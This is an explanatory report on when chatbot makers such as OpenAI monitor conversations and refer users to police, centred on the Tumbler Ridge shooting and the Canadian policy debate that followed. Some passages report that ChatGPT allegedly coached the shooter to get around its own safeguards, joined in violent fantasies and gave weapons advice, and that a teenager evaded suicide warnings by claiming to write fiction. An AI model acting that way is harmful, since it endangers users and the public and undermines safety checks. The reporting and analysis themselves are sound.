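In August 2025 OpenAI did not say how many conversations its staff read, how many users they banned over violence or how many they reported. Facebook had at least published the number of wellness checks its suicide-detection software prompted.

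### Self-harm and teenagers

OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy and because ChatGPT conversations were "uniquely private." Facebook had chosen to refer such cases. OpenAI's reason does not fully explain the exemption, since a conversation about killing somebody else is just as private. The better explanation is that self-harm does not put another person in danger, a distinction the court also made in *Tarasoff*.

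The number of users involved was another reason for an exemption. OpenAI estimated later in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users, or 1.2 million people, wrote about suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. If OpenAI had referred even one in a hundred of them, it would have asked the police to visit about 12,000 people a week, some of whom would have been safer without a visit from armed officers.

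Three weeks after the post, OpenAI changed its position for teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even for creative writing, though it would help an adult write a story that depicted a suicide.

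These rules depend on knowing a user's age. OpenAI planned to estimate it from how people used ChatGPT, and to treat a user as under 18 when in doubt. In some places it might ask for identification, which Altman acknowledged was a privacy compromise for adults. An adult mistaken for a teenager could also lose some privacy under a policy meant for children.

The alerts began on September 29 with a feature that lets a parent and a teenager link their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explained that when software detected possible self-harm, a small, specially trained team would review the situation. If the team saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI would contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they had opted out. The company was still deciding when to call the police or other emergency services, for example if it could not reach a parent.

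OpenAI thought it better to send some false alarms than to stay silent. That choice is easier to defend when the alert goes to a parent than when it goes to the police, because a parent usually knows the teenager and can find out what is wrong by talking to them, while an officer knows little more than what the company has passed on. However, some parents are part of the problem, and the system did nothing for teenagers who had not linked their accounts. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes a later plan for a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact to receive the alerts.

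### The objections to scanned conversations

Many users first heard about the police referrals from news reports, and reacted angrily. Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, an article for the technology news site Futurism. Several thought sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis would make things worse. Others expected OpenAI to report more kinds of behaviour over time, under pressure from governments and the public.

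Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would find a user's location and guard against swatting, in which someone fakes an emergency to get armed police sent to another person's home. A swatter could pose as the victim and type threats into ChatGPT. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and need to keep that writing confidential. The Stack's *OpenAI, Anthropic admissions trigger privacy, compliance concerns* raised a related worry for businesses, quoting a warning that employees often use personal accounts by accident, even where the employer pays for a business version.

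Altman had also called for conversations with AI to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, which seemed hard to reconcile with employees reading them. In his September post, he repeated the comparison with doctors and lawyers but said there would be exceptions, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. The comparison helps OpenAI less than he may have intended, because a therapist's confidentiality also has exceptions, and the *Tarasoff* duty goes beyond anything OpenAI had promised.

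The most developed criticism came from the technology policy blog Techdirt. Its article *OpenAI’s Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) argued that the demands to hold OpenAI liable for Adam Raine's death were understandable but had led the company to spy on its users. In its view, companies facing lawsuits try to shift the risk to someone else, for example by monitoring users and calling the police, rather than develop better judgment. Techdirt doubted that OpenAI's staff could tell when a police visit would get someone killed, and preferred spending on mental health care. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, likewise called the monitoring an "entirely predictable course correction" after the lawsuits and press coverage.

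This argument does not fit the August announcement very well. Techdirt described the reviews as something OpenAI was planning, but OpenAI had described them as existing practice. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June, two months before the Raines sued. The Raines' complaint was also about self-harm, the one kind of danger OpenAI said it was not referring to the police. Their lawsuit may have hastened OpenAI's disclosure of the monitoring, but it did not cause OpenAI to start monitoring.

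Techdirt's argument is much stronger for the changes OpenAI made in September, after the article appeared. The company extended human review to teenagers in distress and said it might contact the authorities about them. These changes closely followed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

### The case for acting on a known threat

A Techdirt reader commented on the article that liability does not have to lead to surveillance. Lawmakers and courts can shape incentives, the reader wrote, and people who want more privacy should admit that it means fewer interventions when someone is in danger. That is a fair answer to Techdirt's claim that the monitoring would not save "the next Adam Raine." Facebook's software had led the police to people at risk, though nobody had measured how many lives it saved.

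The Raines went further in their *First Amended Complaint*, arguing that any reasonable system would have recognised the evidence of Adam's intentions as an emergency, suggested that he seek help, ended the discussion and alerted "the appropriate authorities." *Raine v. OpenAI*, by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, says the most startling allegation is that OpenAI was able to detect such a crisis and intervene but did not. On this view, a company cannot collect signs of danger for its own purposes and then cite privacy to justify ignoring them.

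The reply is persuasive once a person at the company has read a threat. It is less clearly persuasive when only OpenAI's software has scored a message, because the software scores an enormous number of messages and most of the people it flags are probably in no immediate danger. The reply also supports several responses short of calling the police. OpenAI could have ended Adam's conversations or stopped discussing methods with him, and neither would have required an employee to read anything or the company to tell anyone else.

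### What other chatbot makers publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says in its usage policy that a Safeguards Team monitors for violations and may warn users, limit their use or end their access. Its privacy policy gives it broad power to disclose what users write. *Anthropic's New Privacy Policy* (2026), a critical essay, reports that under the version in force since July 8, 2026, the company may share personal data with the authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property.

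As the essay paraphrases it, the clause is broader than OpenAI's threshold. It does not require the harm to be imminent or physical, or the recipient to be the police, so Anthropic could presumably warn an intended victim directly. But the clause only sets out what Anthropic may do, while OpenAI described when its reviewers would consider a referral. The essay suggested that Anthropic changed the wording because of the lawsuits against OpenAI, which is plausible but a guess. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says only that the company "added clarity" about when it may share data, and that the changes apply to consumer accounts, not business ones.

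Anthropic handles government requests separately. It makes an exception to its usual limits on disclosure for emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. The company recorded no emergency requests in one of its published reports on the subject.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. It also sent 15,079 reports about child exploitation to NCMEC. The page has no figure for users Anthropic reported to the police over violence, so outsiders cannot compare its practice with OpenAI's.

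Google and Meta have similar general disclosure clauses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Meta clause that lets the company share information with law enforcement when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent death or deal with illegal activity. The site also quotes a Google clause that requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes, such as complying with the law. That clause comes from the terms of YouTube Kids, so it is weak evidence of how Google treats users of its chatbot, Gemini.

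Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, says it reports suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, according to ConductAtlas. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI's companion chatbots, also sends reports to NCMEC. These reports are compulsory, so they do not indicate what either company would do about a user planning a shooting.

### How a chatbot differs from a platform

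The differences between a chatbot and a social media platform mostly strengthen the case for acting on a danger the company has already found. They give much less support to searching more conversations or calling the police on weak evidence.

Conversations with a chatbot are more private than most social media posts. A threat on a public page can frighten its target or attract helpers, but a threat typed to ChatGPT does neither unless the user takes it further. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, noted that rules for AI platforms would have to deal with "much more intimate and private content" than earlier proposals for social media. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that he saw no significant difference between monitoring chatbots and having Google monitor and report on people's emails, which most people would resist.

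Geist's comparison is a good guide to how much privacy users expect, but an email has a human recipient who can raise the alarm. Michael Adebowale's messages before the murder of Lee Rigby also had a recipient, although that person encouraged him. Usually nobody but the user sees a conversation with ChatGPT, so if the company does nothing about a threat, there may be nobody else who can. Private use therefore weakens the case for monitoring conversations, but a company that does find a threat has more reason to act on it because there may be no other witness.

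The lack of witnesses also makes detection harder. Platforms depend heavily on reports from users, and Facebook's suicide prevention software worked better because it could read friends' worried comments. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that a company works from "fragments of language" cut off from the person's real circumstances. OpenAI usually cannot tell whether a teenager who writes about guns has access to one, while a school or family often can.

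People outside a conversation sometimes find out how a user is misusing a chatbot. In a lawsuit excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, a woman alleges that a man used ChatGPT to write defamatory reports about her in the style of a clinical assessment, and sent them to her family and colleagues. She says that she reported him to OpenAI by name and explained what he was doing, and that the company chose not to intervene. If that is true, OpenAI had a warning from a person, which is usually better evidence than a flag from software. She could warn the company only because he had sent the reports to people she knew.

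The strongest reason to expect more of OpenAI than of Discord is that a chatbot maker's own product answers users, while a platform mostly carries what they write to one another. If ChatGPT helps a user plan an attack, OpenAI's own product has contributed to the plan. OpenAI also has options that a platform lacks. It can train the chatbot to refuse, to question a delusion or to direct the user to help, all without reporting anyone.

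The chatbot's replies can also make a conversation harder to interpret. The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. A reviewer who reads an alarming conversation has to work out how much came from the user and how much the chatbot introduced or encouraged. If the chatbot contributed more, the company may be more responsible, and the conversation is weaker evidence of what the user intended.

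People also use chatbots to write fiction and to express thoughts they would never act on. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 post that users discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A crime novelist may ask the same questions as someone planning a murder, and a person frightened by their own violent thoughts may describe them in detail because they don't want to act on them. This weakens the case for referral more than anything else about chatbots, because the false positives would include people using the service to calm down or look for help. Fear of a police visit might also stop them from writing about such thoughts.

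But a user can also pretend to be writing fiction. OpenAI said in its defence that Adam Raine had got around ChatGPT's warnings by claiming to be building a character. Reviewers can sometimes tell the difference from details a story would not need, such as a real person's address or the user's own schedule, but they may have to read many more of the user's conversations to find them.

Those conversations are often still available, because chatbot makers store much of what users write. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users allow it to train its models on them. In November 2025 OpenAI was resisting a demand from The New York Times for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, according to the company's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet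 in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

A long record can help a reviewer avoid both kinds of error. Months of conversations might show that a user who described a shooting was writing a novel, or that a user who seemed merely curious had been choosing a target. Reading them would also expose far more of an innocent person's life. After an attack, investigators and lawyers could use the same record to pick out warning signs, including many that had looked ordinary when the user wrote them.

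## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's decision not to call the police: June 2025 to May 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, two months before the company disclosed that they could make such reports. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, was a 17-year-old in the small mining town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing gun violence to the chatbot. OpenAI banned her account but did not contact the police, and eight months later she carried out the shooting.

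### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI confirmed the main steps in a letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI shut the account down for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities," BetaKit reported. O'Leary wrote that the company did not refer the account to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

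Her letter does not mention disagreement among the staff. The Wall Street Journal reported the disagreement, and The Decoder summarised its account in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Over several days, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI refers a user to police only when it sees a "credible and imminent risk" that somebody else will be badly hurt.

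The company's two explanations differ slightly. A user can pose an imminent risk without writing down a plan, so a reviewer who looks for planning will refer fewer people than one who looks for risk. OpenAI later changed its criteria on almost exactly this point.

Accounts also differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) wrote that the group of employees debated the question and decided not to call. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that some of them recommended a referral and leaders overruled them, applying a "higher threshold." The province of British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit filed in September 2026 that Altman was among those who overruled the safety team.

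The employees' alarm deserves some weight because they had read the messages, which very few people outside the company have done. But how much weight is hard to judge without knowing how often OpenAI's reviewers pressed for a referral to the police and what the other users went on to do. If reviewers pressed for one every week and no violence followed, the managers' caution looks more reasonable than if this was the only case that year to divide a dozen employees.

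Van Rootselaar's age may also have mattered. OpenAI told BetaKit after the shooting that "overenforcement" could distress young people and their families. It is unclear whether the reviewers knew she was 17. The policy under which OpenAI might contact a suicidal teenager's parents did not exist until September 2025 and would not have covered threats to others.

### The attack and the second account

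On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, her former school, where she killed five children aged 12 and 13 and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that polices the town.

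The public learned of the earlier ban from the Journal about ten days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed that systems that scan for misuse had detected her account.

O'Leary's letter disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which the Journal had not reported. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released her name, and shared it with them as well. The company already had a system for detecting people who open new accounts after being banned for violence, but it had not detected her.

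This makes the June decision look worse in one respect. A ban is a reasonable penalty for breaking a company's rules, but it does little to stop a dangerous person, who can open another account or switch to another service. The company can also miss later warning signs if they appear in an account that nobody connects with the first. If OpenAI thought her too dangerous to keep as a customer, it needed a reason to think the ban would make her less dangerous, and it has not given one.

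### Conversations that remain mostly unpublished

For months, almost nobody outside OpenAI and the police could judge what the reviewers had seen. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reported in late February that the company had not shared the conversations, including ChatGPT's replies, with the public or the Canadian government. Ministers met OpenAI that week but did not discuss the details of the case because the RCMP was still investigating it.

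In September, Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported that an American journalist had revealed some of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT and had learned that the chatbot taught her to get around its own safeguards. The journalist, Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes ChatGPT as telling her, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." In late November, Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, described a media report alleging that ChatGPT had also joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

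These excerpts are damaging, but they are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved than of whether the reviewers made a mistake. Any exchange after the ban must have come from another account, and OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. An exchange from before the ban would be directly relevant to the June decision, especially if the reviewers read it. Reporters also chose the excerpts after the attack, when it was obvious which passages mattered.

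More of the record may become public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### What other people knew

The police knew of Van Rootselaar long before OpenAI did. The RCMP said officers had visited several times over her mental health and had at times taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). Officers last visited in the spring of 2025 over problems including self-harm, shortly before OpenAI's software flagged her account. She had left school at 14, so no teacher saw her regularly.

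The police had also seized guns from the family's home "a couple of years ago" and returned them after a successful court petition, officials told Global News (2026). A relative told The Globe and Mail that the police had returned the guns about a month before the shooting. CJDC-TV's *Why were confiscated guns returned to home of suspect* quoted Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, as saying that people whose guns the police confiscate have a legal right to apply to get them back. Lawyers who spoke to CTV News asked why the police would return guns to a home where they had apprehended a teenager under the Mental Health Act.

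It is still disputed whether she used those guns. Three days after the attack, Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commander in British Columbia, said that police had never before seized the two firearms they believed she had used. But an FBI complaint in October described weapons that Van Rootselaar may have used, including one the RCMP had once confiscated, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). The complaint also said that she had stolen guns from the family's safe and hidden them in her room. The RCMP had refused to give details, which its commissioner considered part of an active investigation, as Bronskill (2026) reported in September in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*.

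Some of the warning signs were on other online services. On Roblox, a gaming platform, Van Rootselaar had made a game that simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall. She wrote on social media about her drug use and about a break from reality in 2023. Around September 2025 she joined a forum for videos of violent deaths, where she posted photographs of guns.

The FBI complaint was against James Bryant, a 30-year-old in Washington state who allegedly knew far more than any company did. The FBI says Bryant and Van Rootselaar discussed the attack in private Discord messages from November 2025 until the day it happened. On January 6 she asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and Bryant said no. Bryant allegedly tried to talk her out of it but never called the police, and minutes before the attack agreed to handle a livestream of it. The Canadian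 Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) reported in October that a grand jury had indicted Bryant for conspiracy to murder. The case has not been tried.

### Whether a referral would have changed anything

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said on February 26 that the shooting "could have been prevented." The main argument for that view is that the police already had much of the context OpenAI lacked and could have combined it with the company's information. A reviewer in San Francisco saw messages from somebody who might have been writing fiction, but an officer in Tumbler Ridge could have connected them with a teenager whom the police had recently visited and whose family owned guns. The spring visit had concerned self-harm, and a report from OpenAI would have been evidence that she was also thinking about harming others.

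A report from OpenAI could most plausibly have made a difference by leading the authorities to withhold or remove the guns. If the relative is right about the date, the police or the courts still had them in June 2025, and the report would have been on file when somebody decided whether to return them. If the guns had already been returned, the report might have given the police a reason to remove them again, since Canadian law allows this over mental health concerns. Neither step required an arrest or proof that she had a plan.

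Canadian police have acted on warnings from abroad about what teenagers write online. In July 2025, police in Louisville, Kentucky, learned that a local 15-year-old had allegedly threatened a school shooting on Discord. They found that the teenager was in regular contact with someone in Canada, whom investigators later traced to Sooke, British Columbia. In March 2026, the RCMP's *Alleged threats of school shooting* (2026) announced a charge against the Canadian youth. CBC News' *Manitoba teen accused of planning school attack now charged with conspiracy* (2026) reported that officers also arrested a 14-year-old in Manitoba that month, after the FBI and Interpol told them about online messages discussing attacks on schools. NetNewsLedger's *School Threat Disrupted* reported that police in Thunder Bay, Ontario, working with the same agencies, searched two addresses and arrested a 13-year-old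 over a possible attack that may have been imminent.

However, these cases are weaker support than they first appear. In each one, the teenager had allegedly been talking to another person, and charges such as conspiracy require an agreement between people, which describing a shooting to ChatGPT does not create. The Sooke case also took about eight months to go from the first warning to a charge, roughly as long as the time between OpenAI's ban and the attack.

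The first argument against Eby's view is that the police had already taken the main steps one would hope a referral would lead to. They had visited the home repeatedly, taken Van Rootselaar into custody for assessment and seized guns, and she still carried out the attack. The Buffalo gunman had also gone through a police referral and a hospital evaluation the year before his attack.

The timing is another difficulty. According to the FBI, she and Bryant began discussing preparations in November 2025, five months after the ban, and in January she was still talking about changing the target. If OpenAI's description of the June messages is accurate, officers who visited that summer would have met a troubled 17-year-old with no definite plan. No one can know whether they would have recorded the visit and left, as police often do after wellness checks, or whether the visit would have made her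 more secretive or persuaded her family to lock up the guns more carefully.

On the evidence so far, a referral would probably have improved the odds of preventing the shooting, but Eby's statement is too confident. A call from Bryant in January would have helped far more, because it could have given the police a target and a likely attacker who was preparing. The most useful evidence about OpenAI's choice is still private: the June conversations, the RCMP's file on the family, and the date the guns were returned to the home.

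### The letter and the new threshold

By February 23, Solomon had summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain when it escalates threats (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). He and three other ministers met the company the next day and were disappointed that it had brought no substantial new measures. Solomon told reporters there was "of course a failure" (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new laws unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach.

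In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered it today. Several months earlier, the company had asked mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to help refine its referral criteria. Reviewers still looked for an imminent and credible risk, but they could now find one even when a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

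This claim amounts to an admission that the June messages contained enough to justify a call to the police, and that the old rule prevented one. It is also almost impossible to check, because OpenAI has published neither the messages nor its detailed criteria. Whoever reapplied the criteria knew that the user had gone on to kill eight people, and knowing that makes ambiguous messages look more threatening. A fairer test would give the new criteria and a mix of old cases, including hers, to reviewers who did not know the outcome. There is no public sign that OpenAI has done this.

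If OpenAI loosened its rule "several months" before February 26, it probably did so before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the rule changed and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). Once OpenAI had decided that its old threshold was too strict, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned for violence under that threshold. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's account would have been flagged to police under the new rule. This criticism relies less on hindsight than the complaint about its June decision, because the company would have had a reason to review the account before the shooting.

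Rechecking old cases means reading more private conversations and perhaps sending the police to people who have done nothing since. But OpenAI could have limited the search to accounts it had already banned over violence, a much smaller group than all the accounts its software had ever flagged.

### What OpenAI promised

In the letter, OpenAI also committed to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, refer distressed users to local helplines, get better at catching banned users who came back, and periodically review the settings at which its software flags possible violence. It promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement." Eby called the changes "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge and said that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds.

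In a video call on March 4, Solomon also asked Altman to have OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon said afterwards that Altman had agreed to apply the new standards to past cases. When BetaKit asked OpenAI about this for *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a spokesperson described other steps but did not confirm that one. OpenAI was also to consider including Canadian experts in reviews of high-risk cases, and to send Solomon a report on how it identified dangerous and repeat offenders. He planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine the report.

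Altman apologised in April in a letter to the town's residents, which the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, published. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the account it banned in June (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the letter was genuine but would not comment further. The passages quoted in the press express regret for the result but don't explain why the managers rejected their employees' advice, the question the Journal's report had raised.

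On April 28 OpenAI published a fuller description of its process. Reviewers can dismiss a flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. When conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI wrote, "we notify law enforcement." In August 2025 the company had written only that it "may" refer such cases. The new wording is a firmer promise, but OpenAI still decides what counts as imminent and credible, and the post creates no obvious penalty for misjudging a case.

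British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI failed to deliver the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had said by April that the direct channel to the police was in place, so the claim seems too broad if it covers every commitment. The claim is harder to rebut on the review of old cases, which the company has not publicly confirmed.

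### How many users OpenAI has referred since

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of referrals it makes to police over violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers January to June 2026, when the new rules applied and the company promised more openness. The page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC of suspected child exploitation, which US law requires OpenAI to report, but gives no figure for the violence referrals, which are voluntary.

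The page also lists government requests, which differ from referrals because officials contact OpenAI first. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in those six months. In the previous six months, it received ten and disclosed data in response to only one, according to its report on the second half of 2025. The increase in requests does not show that OpenAI was calling the police more often.

To judge whether the new threshold was a good one, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI had referred to the police, how many it had banned over violence without referring them, and what the police found when they followed up. The number of referrals alone would still give some idea of how far the threshold had moved. A rule loose enough to catch Van Rootselaar's account must also catch similar accounts, and the public does not know how many of those there are each year.

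### The same company, criticised from both sides

Six months before the Journal's report, OpenAI's critics had mostly complained of surveillance, as Al-Sibai did in an August 2025 article for the technology site Futurism. The site later published the opposite complaint. In February 2026, Christian stressed in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* that leaders had rejected employees' pleas to warn the police. In April, Dupré criticised OpenAI's new safety post under the label "Too Little, Too Late."

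These were three different writers, and Al-Sibai had mostly reported other people's views. No prominent individual seems to have made both the first complaint in August and the second in February. The August critics were largely users, civil liberties lawyers and technology bloggers, while the most vocal critics in February were ministers, the premier and people speaking for the town.

Several privacy experts still had the same concerns after the shooting. Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard of it. He said it would have been good to report Van Rootselaar, but "hindsight's hindsight." He criticized technology companies for keeping their standards so private that a minister had to summon executives to learn them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warned that policies made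 in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one and may cause other harm.

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to ministers on the day of the Ottawa meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026) combined parts of both complaints. They accepted that police arriving unannounced could harm a young person, but objected that OpenAI had weighed that risk on its own and that no Canadian regulator could examine its rules. They also opposed simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them to the police.

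A person can consistently object to software that scans everyone's messages and still expect a company to call the police about a threat its employees have read. These positions are harder to combine here because OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's account by scanning. Without the monitoring that angered users in August, no employee would have read her messages in June, and OpenAI would not have had to decide whether to call the police.

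## The dispute over when a chatbot maker should call the police: 2026

After the public learned of OpenAI's decision, Canadian politicians and academics argued over who should set the threshold for referring users to the police, how low it should be, and whether a chatbot maker can tell a dangerous user from a harmless one. Few thought OpenAI should keep setting it in private.

### Who should set the threshold

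David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, wanted one national rule. According to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), he told reporters that a "clear and transparent threshold" would protect companies as well as the public. A company that reported a user would be following the law, so it would not have to worry about privacy complaints.

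Giansante (2026) made a fuller case for a legal duty in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, published the post as her own opinion, not the clinic's policy. She noted that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient seriously threatens others. She argued that a company that sets its own reporting threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong will tend to do nothing. She rejected the ban on AI tools for under-16s that two local chambers of commerce had requested, because it would not define what companies must do about dangerous users, whatever their age.

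Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, had already rejected such comparisons in his article for CIGI. He wrote that a chatbot maker has to interpret language and predict behaviour, which clinicians find hard even when they know a patient's history and access to weapons. Banks are more comparable than he allows in one respect, because they also report on suspicion and are often unsure. But a bank's report goes to a financial intelligence agency, which decides whether the police need to see it, so a mistaken report can be stopped before the police visit anyone.

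Giansante and Diab disagreed about whether the greater danger was too little reporting or too much, and each was right about a different kind of law. A company with no duty to report loses nothing by staying silent, while a law that punishes only silence gives it no reason to hold back weak reports. That is part of the reason the CyberTipline receives more reports than police can sort. Eby's version would need careful drafting, because protecting companies from privacy complaints would remove one of their few reasons to withhold weak reports.

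Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thought Canada should consider a reporting rule but doubted it would be easy to write. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she predicted that a legal minimum would not differ much from OpenAI's existing policy. If so, it would have changed nothing in June 2025, when OpenAI decided that the messages fell short of that policy. Yet she also thought police should investigate a real concern about people's safety even if the danger was not imminent. That test might well have covered this case, which worried several OpenAI employees. She found it difficult to see how a rule could include such cases without requiring companies to report every suspicion, which police lack the capacity to handle.

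Owen and Hayes wanted Canada to regulate chatbots under the same online harms law as platforms. A regulator would know how each company flagged conversations, when it called the police and how it handled referrals across borders. Companies would also have to assess their products' risks and publish plans to reduce them. Owen and Hayes put less faith in police referrals, calling them a last resort that works only once harm is imminent. Their plan would give a public body a say in the threshold for calling the police, but it doesn't specify what that threshold should be.

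In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist argued for a more limited duty, under which companies would have to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities. He proposed an AI Transparency Act for this purpose in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259* (2026). If the published standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. He opposed starting with a lower threshold because the same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage. His plan would intrude little on users' privacy and would provide figures that everyone else in the dispute lacked, but it would not by itself have led anyone to call the police in June 2025.

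### The case against watching users at all

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to the monitoring that makes referrals possible. In January 2024, she asked why people expect every means of communication to become a window for surveillance (IAPP, *Signal president dives into privacy in an AI world*, 2024). When an interviewer on the business podcast Masters of Scale said that organisers of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol had used Signal, she answered that they had also used the roads and grocery stores.

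In March 2026, Owen interviewed Whittaker about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In his introduction, published in the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), he acknowledged a drawback of her position: there is almost certainly illegal activity on Signal that nobody, including Whittaker, knows about.

Her comparison with roads suits a messaging service that cannot read the messages it carries. ChatGPT is less like a road because it replies to the user, and OpenAI can read both sides of the conversation. The comparison is also an argument against searching for threats, and it offers little guidance on what an employee should do after reading one.

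Constantin (2026) reported in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* that Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, objected to AI companies scoring everything their users do for "badness" and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He wanted them to monitor the models instead, by training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using those to check the general ones.

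Such checks might catch a chatbot that was coaching an attacker, but they would miss a user whose plans the chatbot had properly refused to help with, because the model would have done nothing wrong. Marlinspike also has a commercial interest in the question, since he runs Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations he says only the user can read. A company running such a service can't review messages, so it has nothing to refer to the police unless the user or someone else comes forward.

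### The arithmetic of rare attackers

No chatbot maker has published the numbers needed to work out how many harmless people it would report to the police at a given threshold. An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Software correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Employees then read the flagged conversations and decide whom to refer to the police.

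| Group (invented figures) | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
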